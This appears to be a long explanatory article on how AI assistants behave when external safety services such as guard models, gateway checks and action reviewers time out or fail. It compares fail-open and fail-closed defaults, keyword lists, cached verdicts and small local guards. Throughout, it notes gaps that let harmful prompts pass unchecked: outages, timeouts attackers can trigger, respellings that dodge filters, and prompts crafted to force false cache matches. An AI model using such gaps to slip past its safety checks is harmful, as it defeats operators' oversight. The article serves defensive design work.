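# Degraded operating modes for AI assistants when safety services are unavailable

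## What happens when an assistant's safety checks stop answering?

A degraded operating mode is a planned way of running an AI assistant with reduced protection, reduced service or both while one of its safety services is unavailable. A safety service is a component outside the assistant's main model that checks prompts, answers or actions and can block them. Operators often rent these services from another company or run them on separate machines, so they can go down while the assistant keeps working. The operator then needs a policy on whether to let all unchecked messages through, refuse them all, or use one of several arrangements in between.

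### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks a company's assistant to summarise a contract and email the summary to a colleague. The message usually goes first to a gateway, software that passes traffic between the application and the model. The gateway sends the text to a safety service, often a guard model, which is trained to label text as allowed or disallowed under a content policy. The service returns a verdict on that text. If the verdict is favourable, the main model writes an answer, which is also checked before the customer sees it.

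Because this assistant can send mail, it is an agent, meaning an assistant that acts through tools, such as by running commands, sending mail or editing files. When the main model proposes a call to the mail tool, an action reviewer (a model or service that approves or blocks a proposed tool call before it runs) can check it, and several companies sell products for this. Whatever a tool returns may also need a check, because a document or web page can contain a prompt injection, which is hidden instructions meant to make an assistant act against its user's wishes. Microsoft's Foundry platform supports checks on user input, tool calls, tool responses and output, using classification models from a separate product, Azure AI Content Safety. The checks on tool calls and tool responses are still in preview.

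TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes checks that run at different times. A check that rewrites the prompt, such as by removing a card number, finishes before the model starts. A check that only judges the prompt runs alongside the model, and the gateway cancels the model's run if the prompt fails. A tool runs only after every check on the call has passed. Output checks need the complete answer, so the gateway skips them when an application streams its answers, showing the text as the model produces it. If a streaming chatbot on that gateway has no tools, an outage can therefore affect only its input checks.

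Developers train the main model to refuse certain requests, and that training stays in the model even when every external safety check is down. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, saw something similar when it used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had supplied the model without the additional safeguards of generally available models, but the model still pushed back on certain requests. This observation comes from one company and includes no refusal rate, so it doesn't show how much protection remains.

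An assistant can also lose the protections inside its model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and concluded that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) removes these protections, while controls on the platform outside the model can persist. An operator who serves a fine-tuned model may therefore depend on external checks for most of its protection.

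### Five ways to get no verdict

A safety check that times out or returns an error has not judged the request, so an operator who counts these failures as blocks will mistake an outage for a wave of bad prompts. In AISIX, another gateway, the metrics give the same "blocked" label to requests that broke a rule and requests that the gateway stopped because it received no verdict. Only a separate error field distinguishes them, according to *Guardrail Behavior*, a page of the product's documentation.

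The simplest failure is a total outage, in which no call gets through. Cisco's *Network Connectivity Issue in eu-central-1* (2026) describes a fault of roughly this kind. On 7 May 2026, a network problem in one European cloud region affected AI Defense, the company's guardrail service, including the interface that customers' software calls. Cisco had a fix in place after two hours and 42 minutes.

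A safety service can also be running but too slow. The gateway waits for a set time and then gives up, and vendors set very different limits. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, waits 30 seconds by default for a safety service from the company Gray Swan, according to its *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, and ten seconds for a similar service from Palo Alto Networks, according to its *PANW Prisma AIRS*. Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, gave Cloudflare's limit as two seconds. A shorter limit reduces the user's wait, but more checks time out before they return a verdict.

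Retries recover some unanswered checks but add delay. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* can be set to resend a check after a timeout or a dropped connection, and each attempt gets the full time limit. If that limit is five seconds, the user may wait ten seconds with one retry, or 30 seconds with the maximum of five, before the gateway stops waiting for a verdict.

A safety service may be working for other customers but reject an operator's calls because that operator has used up its quota. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* groups rate limits with timeouts as transient errors that a retry may fix. That is reasonable for a per-second or per-minute limit, but less so for a monthly quota that ran out on the 20th.

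Sometimes a safety service replies, but the gateway can't use the reply. Gray Swan's service is supposed to return a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for likelier violations. LiteLLM counts the check as failed if the number is missing, outside that range or sent as text, or if the reply includes an error flag, even alongside a valid score. A check can also fail because the gateway can't read the item being checked, such as an audio transcript containing bytes that do not decode. *Guardrail Behavior* treats this as a failure that can affect every kind of check, including simple keyword filters that never call an outside service.

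In the remaining kind of failure, which is harder to notice, one category of check stops working while the others continue. Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) records that at 16:31 UTC on 27 October 2026 the company began investigating intermittent failures in "unsafe topic detection". The affected product inspects prompts before they reach a customer's assistant. Three minutes later, Cloudflare marked the fault as identified and wrote that it was still working on a fix. It did not say in either entry what happened to the prompts that arrived in the meantime.

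A fault in the unsafe-topic model of Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps could leave the product's other checks working. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture*, the detections run in parallel, each with a model specific to one threat. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists separate results for personal data, prompt injection, unsafe topics and topics that the customer defines. The unsafe-topic model covers fourteen categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm, according to Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection*. During such a fault, a prompt containing a card number may well trip the personal-data check as usual, while a question about building a weapon would meet no working check outside the main model.

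What happens to such a prompt depends on the customer's rules. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) explains that the detections only attach results to a request as metadata, and the customer writes rules that act on them. Radwan and Deschamps gave a typical rule, which blocks the prompt if the "unsafe topic detected" field is true. They also explained that when the two seconds run out, the system goes ahead with whichever detections have finished. According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_detected*, the field is true exactly when the list of detected categories is not empty. I infer from the design that an unfinished detection leaves that list empty, though Cloudflare does not state this. If so, the rule does not block the prompt, which passes as though it were clean.

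An earlier fault affected another Cloudflare product, AI Gateway. For 21 minutes on 26 May 2026, it did not correctly scan certain prompts for leaks of sensitive data, according to *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026), Pingoru's copy of the company's notice.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

When a safety check returns no verdict, a fail-open system lets the item through and a fail-closed system blocks it. Vendors have used both defaults, sometimes within a single product.

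Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud fails open. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response has HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, and includes an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". A prompt that the filter catches produces a 400 error. An application that checks only status codes will therefore mistake an unfiltered answer for one that passed the filter. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object, and those who want their application to fail closed can withhold any answer that includes it.

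LiteLLM's general-purpose connection to outside safety services fails closed by default, meaning it blocks requests it cannot check. Two settings control this behavior. The narrower one applies when the service is unreachable, which includes network errors, timeouts and status codes 502, 503 and 504, which typically come from an intermediate server. The broader one applies to any error, including a malformed reply. LiteLLM's stated reason for the default is that a guardrail is usually a security control, and it recommends setting the broader option to fail open only for operators who need availability more than security.

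Web services conventionally report an exhausted quota with status code 429, which is not one of the three codes the narrower setting covers. An operator who opens only that setting will therefore keep serving users through an outage but block every request once the quota runs out.

The effects of failing open or closed also depend on the stage of the request. A gateway that fails closed when the input check is down blocks the request before the operator pays to run the main model. When the output check is down, the model has already written its answer, and a gateway that fails closed returns an error message instead.

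LiteLLM fails closed by default, but some of the safety services that connect to it do not, so knowing which gateway an assistant uses is not enough to predict its behaviour in an outage. The Gray Swan connection fails open unless the operator changes it. The Palo Alto Networks connection blocks requests, as does LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* connection, where the user gets an error and the unscanned text never goes to the model. By default, Fiddler's connection fails closed if LiteLLM cannot reach Fiddler's service, but fails open if the service answers and one of its internal checks times out or breaks.

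By contrast, an older page of TrueFoundry's documentation says the gateway continues processing requests by default when a guardrail has an error. The current overview lists three strategies. "Enforce" blocks on violations and on errors, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks on violations only, and "Audit" logs violations and lets everything through. TrueFoundry calls the second strategy "the safest default" because a provider's outage will not break the customer's application. That phrase reads more like a recommendation than a description of the preset option.

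LiteLLM's default guards against harmful text getting through, while TrueFoundry's advice guards against the assistant becoming unavailable. Each makes sense for some users. Defaults also change. AISIX failed open until version 0.11.0 and now fails closed, so a guardrail whose configuration file omits the setting now blocks requests it used to let through. Mend's software library, which adds guardrails to calls to OpenAI's models, still lets calls continue by default when a check fails to run, and leaves developers to inspect the results.

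### Counting what gets through

Two rates describe how well a check works. The catch rate is the share of harmful items it blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. In an invented example, an assistant receives 10,000 messages in a day, 200 of them harmful. A check that blocks 180 of the harmful messages and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The same example can be reworked with a tenth of the verdicts missing, evenly across both groups, and then with all of them missing.

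| Situation | Harmful messages stopped (of 200) | Catch rate | Harmless messages stopped (of 9,800) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict arrives | 180 | 90% | 490 | 5% |
| A tenth missing, fail-open | 162 | 81% | 441 | 4.5% |
| A tenth missing, fail-closed | 182 | 91% | 1,421 | 14.5% |
| All missing, fail-open | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| All missing, fail-closed | 200 | 100% | 9,800 | 100% |

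When a tenth of the verdicts are missing, failing closed stops 20 more harmful messages than failing open but turns away 980 more harmless ones. That 49-to-1 ratio matches the ratio of harmless to harmful messages in the traffic, so an assistant with more hostile users would turn away fewer harmless messages for each harmful one it stopped. The count excludes the main model's own refusals, which would stop some of the harmful messages that pass. It also assumes that verdicts go missing at random. If an attacker can make a check time out on purpose, more of the unchecked messages will be harmful, and failing open will do worse than the table shows.

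### Between the two extremes

Five kinds of degraded mode fall between serving everything and refusing everything. An operator can check messages against a blocklist, which is a stored list of banned words, patterns or fingerprints, and reuse verdicts that the safety service gave earlier. It can run a smaller guard model on its own machines. It can limit the assistant's features, such as by switching off image generation or file uploads while ordinary chat continues. It can hold requests until the safety service returns or a person has reviewed them. Or it can leave an agent running without its riskier tools. The customer with the contract would then get a summary but have to send it to the colleague themselves.

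## What can keyword lists and cached decisions still stop?

An operator can keep a blocklist and a store of earlier decisions on its own machines, where they keep working when a rented safety service does not. Both also take very little computing power to run. The research group EleutherAI used a blocklist to screen documents before training a model on them, and its paper *Deep Ignorance* describes the lookups as needing trivial computing power and adding trivial delay compared with a machine-learning model.

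### From message to match

A keyword filter first standardizes the text, typically by changing capitals to lower case and collapsing repeated spaces. It may also reduce each word to its dictionary form, so that "bombs" becomes "bomb". It then compares the result with its stored entries, which can be words, phrases or patterns such as sixteen digits in a row. If an entry matches, the filter's simplest response is to reject the message.

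NVIDIA's video-generating Cosmos models have a keyword filter. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how the filter reduces the words of a prompt to their dictionary forms, compares them with a fixed list and rejects the whole prompt if any word matches. A guard model runs alongside it for prompts whose harm is less explicit.

Other systems use a keyword match only to select text for further review. *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (2025) built a list of 550 words, including "bomb", "suicide" and "revenge", by scoring how much more often each word appeared in harmful prompts than in the dataset overall. EleutherAI approved about 90% of documents at the first stage and sent any with two or more listed terms to a classifier. According to its paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), adding the classifier reduced false positives but increased false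 negatives. If an outage disables the reviewing model, an operator who blocks every match should therefore expect more false alarms than usual and somewhat fewer misses.

Small choices in the matching step have large effects. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a keyword score that ignores word boundaries, so "harm" matches "harmless" and "drug" matches "drugstore". It gave 30 points to a model's polite refusal containing "address", "harmful" and "illegal", while a dangerous answer that used none of the listed words would score zero. An operator who screens answers with such a list could mistakenly block the main model's refusals.

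A hypothetical operator's emergency list has three entries: "pipe bomb", "overdose" and a pattern that matches the company's access keys, which are "KEY-" followed by twelve digits.

| Prompt | What the filter does | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|
| How do I build a pipe bomb? | Blocks it on "pipe bomb" | Yes |
| My toddler swallowed six paracetamol. Is that an overdose? | Blocks it on "overdose" | No, this is an urgent medical question |
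| How do I make a metal tube explode in a crowd? | Lets it through | No, this paraphrases the first prompt |
| Wie baue ich eine Rohrbombe? | Lets it through | No, this is the first prompt in German |
| Why does KEY-482913306174 return an error? | Blocks it on the key pattern | Yes, the prompt would leak a secret |
| Summarise this contract in one page. | Lets it through | Yes |

The filter blocks two of the four prompts it should block and wrongly blocks one of the two it should allow. Adding "Rohrbombe" would catch the German prompt, but the same request would still get through in every other language. Removing "overdose" would let the parent's question through, but also questions about how to overdose on purpose. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) lists the same weaknesses in the keyword filter it used for comparison, and adds that users can get past such filters by encoding their text.

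### How the filters score

Recent comparisons of pattern filters with models mostly concern prompt injection and misbehaving agents, so they are an imperfect guide to ordinary chat. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) concerns a standard for connecting assistants to tools. A rule engine alone caught 61% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 6%, while a pipeline with several further stages caught 95% with a rate of 12%. The 95% figure counts every flagged item as caught, and the pipeline referred 68.5% of all traffic onwards instead of deciding on it.

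*StepShield* (2026) found a much worse trade-off when it tested monitors for rogue agents. A pattern-based guard caught 86% of the bad cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the bad cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. Because only about 8% of the test cases were bad, roughly nine in ten of the pattern guard's alerts were false, compared with four in ten of the judge's.

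These two filters differ far more in how often they raise false alarms than in how much they catch. The false-alarm rate depends largely on how broad the patterns are and how closely harmless traffic resembles harmful traffic, so an operator can't rely on a published rate. Running the list on a day of old traffic before any outage would give a better estimate.

A model isn't necessarily better than pattern matching, either. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a classifier trained to spot prompt injections did substantially better than pattern matching and caught 88.8% of them, with 7% false alarms. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model trained for general safety, caught 43.7% and flagged 45.9% of harmless text, which is close to guessing.

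The best recent evidence on hateful chat comes from an audit of AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod uses machine learning but behaves much like a word list. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent AutoMod messages from four datasets through private test channels. At its strictest setting, it caught 22% of the hateful messages and blocked 16% of the harmless ones. On two datasets of hate expressed without open abuse, it caught only 6% and 7%.

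The team then replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, and AutoMod blocked all of them. It also blocked 98.5% of harmless sentences that used sensitive terms in educational or supportive ways, and 89.5% at a milder setting. Respelling a term or adding spaces and punctuation cut the catch rate from 100% to as little as 4%, although AutoMod still caught most disguised versions of a few very common slurs. Better normalisation would catch some of the disguised terms, but not hateful messages that contain no slur.

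An older study, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), measured whom false alarms affect. It examined C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers had dropped every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the removed pages fell into largely sexual groups, and others concerned medicine, law and politics. In a sample of removed pages that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

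Those percentages would probably be lower in an assistant's traffic, because a chat prompt has far fewer words than a web page and so fewer chances to match. The imbalance could well persist, because it comes from which words are on the list. An operator who uses a public list during an outage also takes on this bias.

A keyword list catches some requests that the main model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested 647 requests, each worded at three levels of bluntness. The main model answered 340 of the softest versions and only 12 of the bluntest. Trained guards also caught blunt requests more reliably. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest requests but only 4% of the soft ones that the model answered. These results are for guard models, but keyword lists depend even more on blunt wording. A list may therefore add less protection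 than its catch rate suggests if the main model already refuses well.

### Reusing earlier verdicts

Two kinds of cache, or store of earlier results, are useful here. One holds the safety service's verdicts on prompts it has already judged. The other holds vetted answers to common questions.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding checks to assistants, can store verdicts from three of its guard models. According to NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache*, the library standardizes the spacing in a prompt and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice is unique to each text. If it finds that hash in the cache, it returns the stored verdict without calling the guard model. The example configuration keeps 10,000 records per model and discards the least-used ones when the cache is full.

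Exact matching is safe because the guard model has already judged the same text. Unless the policy has changed since, a fresh call would nearly always return the same verdict, right or wrong. But people seldom type the same thing twice. *SemanticALLI* (2026) ran 500 prompts through a cache of complete answers and got no exact matches. The match rate should be higher where users click suggested questions or paste attack prompts found online. It should be lower for output checks, since NVIDIA's judges the user's prompt and the model's answer together, and both would have to repeat.

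Most verdict caches exist to save time and money, and their settings can make them useless in an outage. Cisco's *Verdict cache* documents a default lifetime of 30 seconds and a limit of 4,096 entries. At that setting, every stored verdict would expire within the first 30 seconds of an outage like Cisco's in May 2026. Cisco describes misses as safe because a miss runs the judge again, but the judge is unavailable during an outage.

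Routine repairs can also empty a cache. Cisco's design can invalidate all earlier verdicts when the operator reloads the configuration, which is normally sensible because the rules may have changed. NVIDIA's cache is held in memory, so a restart erases it. An engineer who restarts the gateway to clear a fault may delete the only verdicts available. NVIDIA suggests a shared store that survives the restart of any one machine, but operators would have to modify the library to use it.

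### Matching by similarity

A cache gets more hits if it also accepts prompts that mean roughly the same thing. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cache then compares a new prompt q with a stored prompt x by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(q, x) = (v_q · v_x) / (‖v_q‖ ‖v_x‖)

A score near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction. The cache finds the closest stored prompt and reuses its entry if the score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, *SemanticALLI* found matches for 194 of the 500 prompts that had no exact match.

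A small change in wording can reverse the right decision. "How do I unlock my phone without the passcode?" is close to "How do I unlock my wife's phone without the passcode?", so a cache might apply the first question's approval to the second. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why a stricter similarity threshold may not help. The similarity score compares the two questions, but safe reuse depends on whether the stored result suits the new question. If an unsuitable question scores at least as high as a suitable one, any threshold that admits the suitable question also admits the unsuitable one.

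*TweakLLM* (2025) measured the trade-off on pairs of questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of matches returned an answer that did not fit the question. A stricter setup with a different matching model cut that to 3% but found only about a fifth of the pairs it should have matched.

The errors can be worse for safety. *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested caches on 3,225 pairs of requests built around changes that can make an old answer unsuitable, such as whether the user has authorisation or what a tool has returned. With GPTCache, a widely used open-source cache, 21.2% of reused answers were unsafe at a threshold of 0.70 and 10.4% at 0.90. With another cache, vCache, 0.8% were unsafe at a threshold of 0.99. Attackers can also write prompts to trigger a false match. In a separate test, all such prompts triggered a false match in GPTCache at 0.70,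 and 23% did at 0.90.

Pan and colleagues' system, SafeCache, compares the conditions under which the old answer was safe with the facts of the new request. It reuses the answer in clear cases, sends borderline cases to a model that checks them, and has the main model write a new answer for the rest. Fewer than 0.5% of its reused answers were unsafe. If the checking model were also down, the system could send borderline cases to the main model instead. When the team tested this change, unsafe reuse fell to zero, but safe reuse fell from 36% of requests to 23%. During an outage, though, the new answers would go out unchecked.

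These results concern reused answers. With cached verdicts, an operator could limit the damage by reusing "block" verdicts for similar prompts but "allow" verdicts only for exact matches. The system would then err by blocking harmless messages rather than allowing harmful ones.

### Answers vetted in advance

A store of answers vetted before an outage can be used during it without a new output check. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such stores work in large assistants and search engines. The operator picks frequent questions from old logs and prepares a good answer to each, using a larger model, human reviewers or both. The serving system can read the store but not change it.

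In simulations by the Apple team, vetted answers served only 8.2% of chat prompts and 2.2% of search queries, at matching thresholds chosen to keep errors at roughly 1% to 2%. Many suitable matches scored just below the threshold. For example, "What's the word on my dog having honey?" can score too low to match "Can my dog have honey?", although the same answer serves both.

The team's system, Krites, recovers some of these by having a language model judge near misses in the background. Once the judge approves a pairing, later users who ask the same thing get the vetted answer. In a simulation that assumed a perfect judge, this raised coverage to 19.4% of chat prompts and 8.6% of search queries. A real judge may come close, since Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 sampled pairs. Approved pairings would remain available in an outage until the cache discarded them, but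 Krites could add new ones only while the judge was running.

An operator who served only vetted answers during an outage would therefore turn away at least four in five chat users. This approach suits a help desk with a few dozen common questions better than a general assistant.

Vetted answers also go out of date. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a cache that stores a timestamp with each answer and stops reusing the answer when the risk that it is stale gets too high. The cache also rejects a match if either question names something absent from the other, so a question about the price of an iPhone 16 Pro does not get the answer for the iPhone 16.

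### What a local list misses between updates

Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about phishing and malware sites, has long used local lists and now combines them with live lookups. Google's *Real Time Mode* describes how the browser or other software hashes the web address and sends the first four bytes of the hash to Google's server. The server finds any dangerous addresses whose hashes begin with those bytes and returns the full hashes, and the software looks for an exact match. If the request fails, the result is "UNSURE", and the software checks a threat list stored on the device.

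When the server is completely unreachable, that list blocks nothing by itself. It holds only the first four bytes of each hash, and the hashes of a harmless address and a dangerous one can start with the same four bytes, so the server must confirm any match. According to Google's *Local List Mode*, if the confirming call fails, the procedure returns "SAFE" unless the device received the address's full hash earlier and that hash has not expired.

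The list is more useful in a partial fault. Chrome's standard protection switches to the local list for a while after several live lookups fail in a row (Google, 2024). It does the same if it cannot reach the privacy server, run by Fastly, that hides users' internet addresses from Google, though Google's own server may still be up and able to confirm a match. Google's *No Storage Real Time Mode*, which has no local list, returns "SAFE" as soon as a lookup fails.

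An operator building an address list for outages can avoid the confirmation step by storing full hashes. Each takes 32 bytes instead of four, which is little extra storage for a server.

A local list that stores full hashes can still be out of date. Google wrote in 2024 that Chrome's list updated every 30 to 60 minutes, while most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes. If a site lasts ten minutes and Google lists it immediately, a device that updates every 30 minutes has a one-in-three chance of receiving an update while the site is up, and one that updates hourly has a one-in-six chance. If the outage also stops updates, the local list will miss every unsafe site that appears after the outage begins.

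This method still works much better for web addresses than for free text. Yandex's *URL and hashing* describes how the software rewrites an address in a standard form, derives shorter versions from its host and path, and hashes each of them. Links to the same page therefore produce the same hash, and one entry can cover a whole site. A request in ordinary language has no standard form, so changing one word produces an unrelated hash. Rewording a request also takes little effort, whereas a scammer has to set up a new address.

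### Emergency bans and fixed strings

Operators sometimes ban words outright to gain time. In January 2024, after sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X, the company blocked searches for her name. Associated Press' *X blocks some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images circulate* (2024) reported that searching for her name on Monday 29 January returned an error message. X called the block a temporary precaution. The Independent's *X blocks searches for Taylor Swift over explicit AI images* found that searches for "taylorswift" and "Taylor Swift AI" also failed. But putting her name in quotation marks still brought up posts that mentioned it, according to Associated Press. X lifted the block that evening, as Los Angeles Times' *Taylor Swift searches return to X after temporary block* (2024) reported.

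No safety service had failed in that case, but the trade-off would be similar in an outage. The ban made the images harder to find without removing them, and it affected fans who were posting in support of the singer. It was tolerable partly because it was short and covered only one name.

Lists work best when harmful content can be identified by its exact text, as with a known malicious link. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) reports that simple rules handled malicious links in a model's answers with 100% accuracy, taking 1.06 seconds per query. It also warns that such rules fail when the harm depends on the text's meaning. The paper mentions that these rules can consult Google Safe Browsing, but a rule that depends on a live lookup needs its own fallback.

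Contact details and leaked credentials also suit a list. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* gives the example of a friendly product review that includes an email address. A language model classifies it as safe, but a fixed rule blocks it because the site's policy forbids contact details. That rule would work just as well with the model offline, as would rules for access keys with a standard prefix, card numbers, and the exact text of a known attack prompt. A password such as "sunflower" has no format to match, so it would get through unless the operator had listed that word.

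## How much protection does a smaller local guard model keep?

A blocklist blocks only the wording it lists, while a guard model can often detect a harmful request in new words or another language. Some guard models are small enough to run beside the gateway on an ordinary server during an outage. In English-language tests, the small models usually score a few points below large ones from the same family. The gap is often wider in other languages, and models of every size do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

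### From a conversation to a block

Most well-known guard models are language models retrained to write verdicts. The gateway sends the guard a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and instructions for formatting its reply. Meta's Llama Guard models write "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories involved. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow and others would not (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

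A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" first calculates a probability for every token it could write next. An operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score from 0 to 1. Other guards are encoders, which read the whole text in one pass and directly return a score, or one score for each category of harm.

The gateway blocks a text if its score reaches a set threshold. If three messages score 0.92, 0.55 and 0.30, a threshold of 0.8 blocks one and a threshold of 0.5 blocks two. Lowering the threshold blocks more messages, which raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Two guards can give the same message very different scores, so an operator can't simply copy the rented service's threshold to the local guard.

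Comparing guards' catch rates is fairer when their thresholds are set to give the same false-alarm rate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) made this comparison between LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a larger guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Their overall accuracy was similar, but when each guard wrongly blocked 1% of harmless text, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful text and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

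In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 200 of them harmful, each guard would block 98 harmless messages at that setting. LeanGuard would block about 90 harmful ones and the reasoning guard about 20. The reasoning guard's scores bunch near 0 and 1, so moving its threshold does little to separate doubtful cases. It also needs about 100 times as much computation, which makes it a poor choice for a fallback that has to start suddenly on modest hardware.

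### Memory and speed

A guard is local if it runs on the same machine as the gateway, or inside the same process, with its weights (its stored parameters) already in memory, so a check needs no network call. A guard on another server in the same building is not local, because a network fault can cut it off. A guard whose weights the operator plans to download when an outage begins is not local either.

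The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters. At the commonly used two bytes per parameter, it needs about 1.2 GB for its weights, plus some working memory. YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026, comes in the same size. It also explains its verdicts and accepts categories that the operator defines, according to a comparison in *TRACE* (2026).

Quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, saves more memory. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta shrank a one-billion-parameter guard from 2.8 GB to 0.4 GB. Meta removed a quarter of the model's layers, cut the parameters to four bits each, and trained the result to imitate a larger Llama Guard. The compressed model ran on a Motorola phone.

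Some guard models need only an ordinary processor. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several that were run on a six-core desktop machine without using a graphics chip.

| Guard | Parameters | Hardware | Time per check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT encoder | 66 million | Desktop processor | 24 ms | da Cruz Filho and colleagues |
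| Qwen2.5-0.5B, quantised | 0.5 billion | Desktop processor | 128 ms | da Cruz Filho and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, compressed | 1.1 billion | Phone | Up to 2.5 s before the first token | Fedorov and colleagues |

All three are fast enough for one user, but during an outage the guard has to check every user's traffic at once. Working on one text at a time, the desktop machine could check about 40 texts a second with the encoder and about eight with the quantised model. A service that needs 100 checks a second would need three of these machines for the encoder or 13 for the quantised model. With fewer machines, checks would queue and time out, and the local guard would fail in much the same way as the service it replaced.

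Some small guards detect a narrower range of threats. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a pair of lightweight models for detecting prompt injections and similar attacks, is poor at recognising unsafe prompts in general, according to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026). Llama Guard 3 1B has the opposite weakness and did little better than guessing in the prompt-injection test described earlier. An assistant that answers the public and also reads web pages may need both kinds of local guard.

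### What a smaller model gives up

Comparing sizes within one family is more informative than comparing rival products, since the models share a policy and much of their training. Many of these tests report an F1 score, which combines the catch rate R with the precision P, the share of blocked items that really were harmful:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect guard scores 1, or 100 when a paper uses percentages. Fedorov and colleagues compared three versions of Llama Guard 3 on Meta's internal test set.

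| Version | Weights | English F1 | False alarms, English | False alarms, German | False alarms, Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| 1B | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| 1B, compressed | 0.4 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% | 13.5% | 13.0% |

The compressed model is less than a thirtieth the size of the 8B model, and its F1 score in English is only 0.035 lower. But it raises twice as many false alarms in English and about four times as many in German, which an operator with German-speaking customers would notice soon after switching over.

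The smallest Qwen3Guard model scores about two points below the largest on English prompts, and about ten points below it on prompts in about 40 languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives average F1 scores in English of 88.1 for the 0.6B model, 89.3 for 4B and 90.0 for 8B. The multilingual scores are 74.8, 81.6 and 85.0.

The English averages are somewhat higher than an operator should expect. Qwen3Guard can treat "controversial" text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the report uses the better mode's score on each test, but an operator has to choose one mode in advance. With strict mode throughout, the English averages fall to 84.7 for the smallest model and 86.2 for the largest. The gap between them hardly changes.

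da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured the decision to block or allow more directly. They had Llama Guard 3 8B label about 97,000 prompts and trained much smaller models on its labels, a method known as distillation. On a separate English test set, the 8B teacher caught 73.6% of harmful prompts and a 0.5B student caught 70.8%. The student also raised slightly fewer false alarms, 3.8% against 4.8%. The DistilBERT encoder caught more than either, 77.1%, but wrongly blocked 10.3% of harmless prompts.

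Those catch rates are for the full-precision student, but the 128-millisecond time is for the quantised version. Quantising the student lowered its average F1 for naming the right category from 0.503 to 0.467. The paper doesn't give the quantised model's catch rate, so an operator shouldn't assume it is still 70.8%.

Guards of every size had trouble with harmful medical, legal and financial advice, and even the 8B teacher caught only about one case in seven. When a model got a harmful prompt wrong, it usually labeled the prompt safe rather than choosing the wrong category. A larger local guard would not fix this. The researchers blame their definition of the category, which overlaps with both harmless advice and ordinary crime.

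A small local guard may also improve on the rented service by checking streamed answers, which the gateway described earlier leaves unchecked. One variant of Qwen3Guard classifies each token as the main model generates it, with a modest loss of accuracy. An operator could use this variant during an outage and might reasonably leave it on afterwards.

### How guards compare outside their own families

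Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested the claim that no guard can be strict, fast and permissive towards harmless requests at once. They ran 22 guard configurations on five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly legitimate prompts. Some of the legitimate prompts only looked harmful, such as questions about medicine or law. The configurations included commercial services, small classifiers, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4o given moderation instructions of three different lengths.

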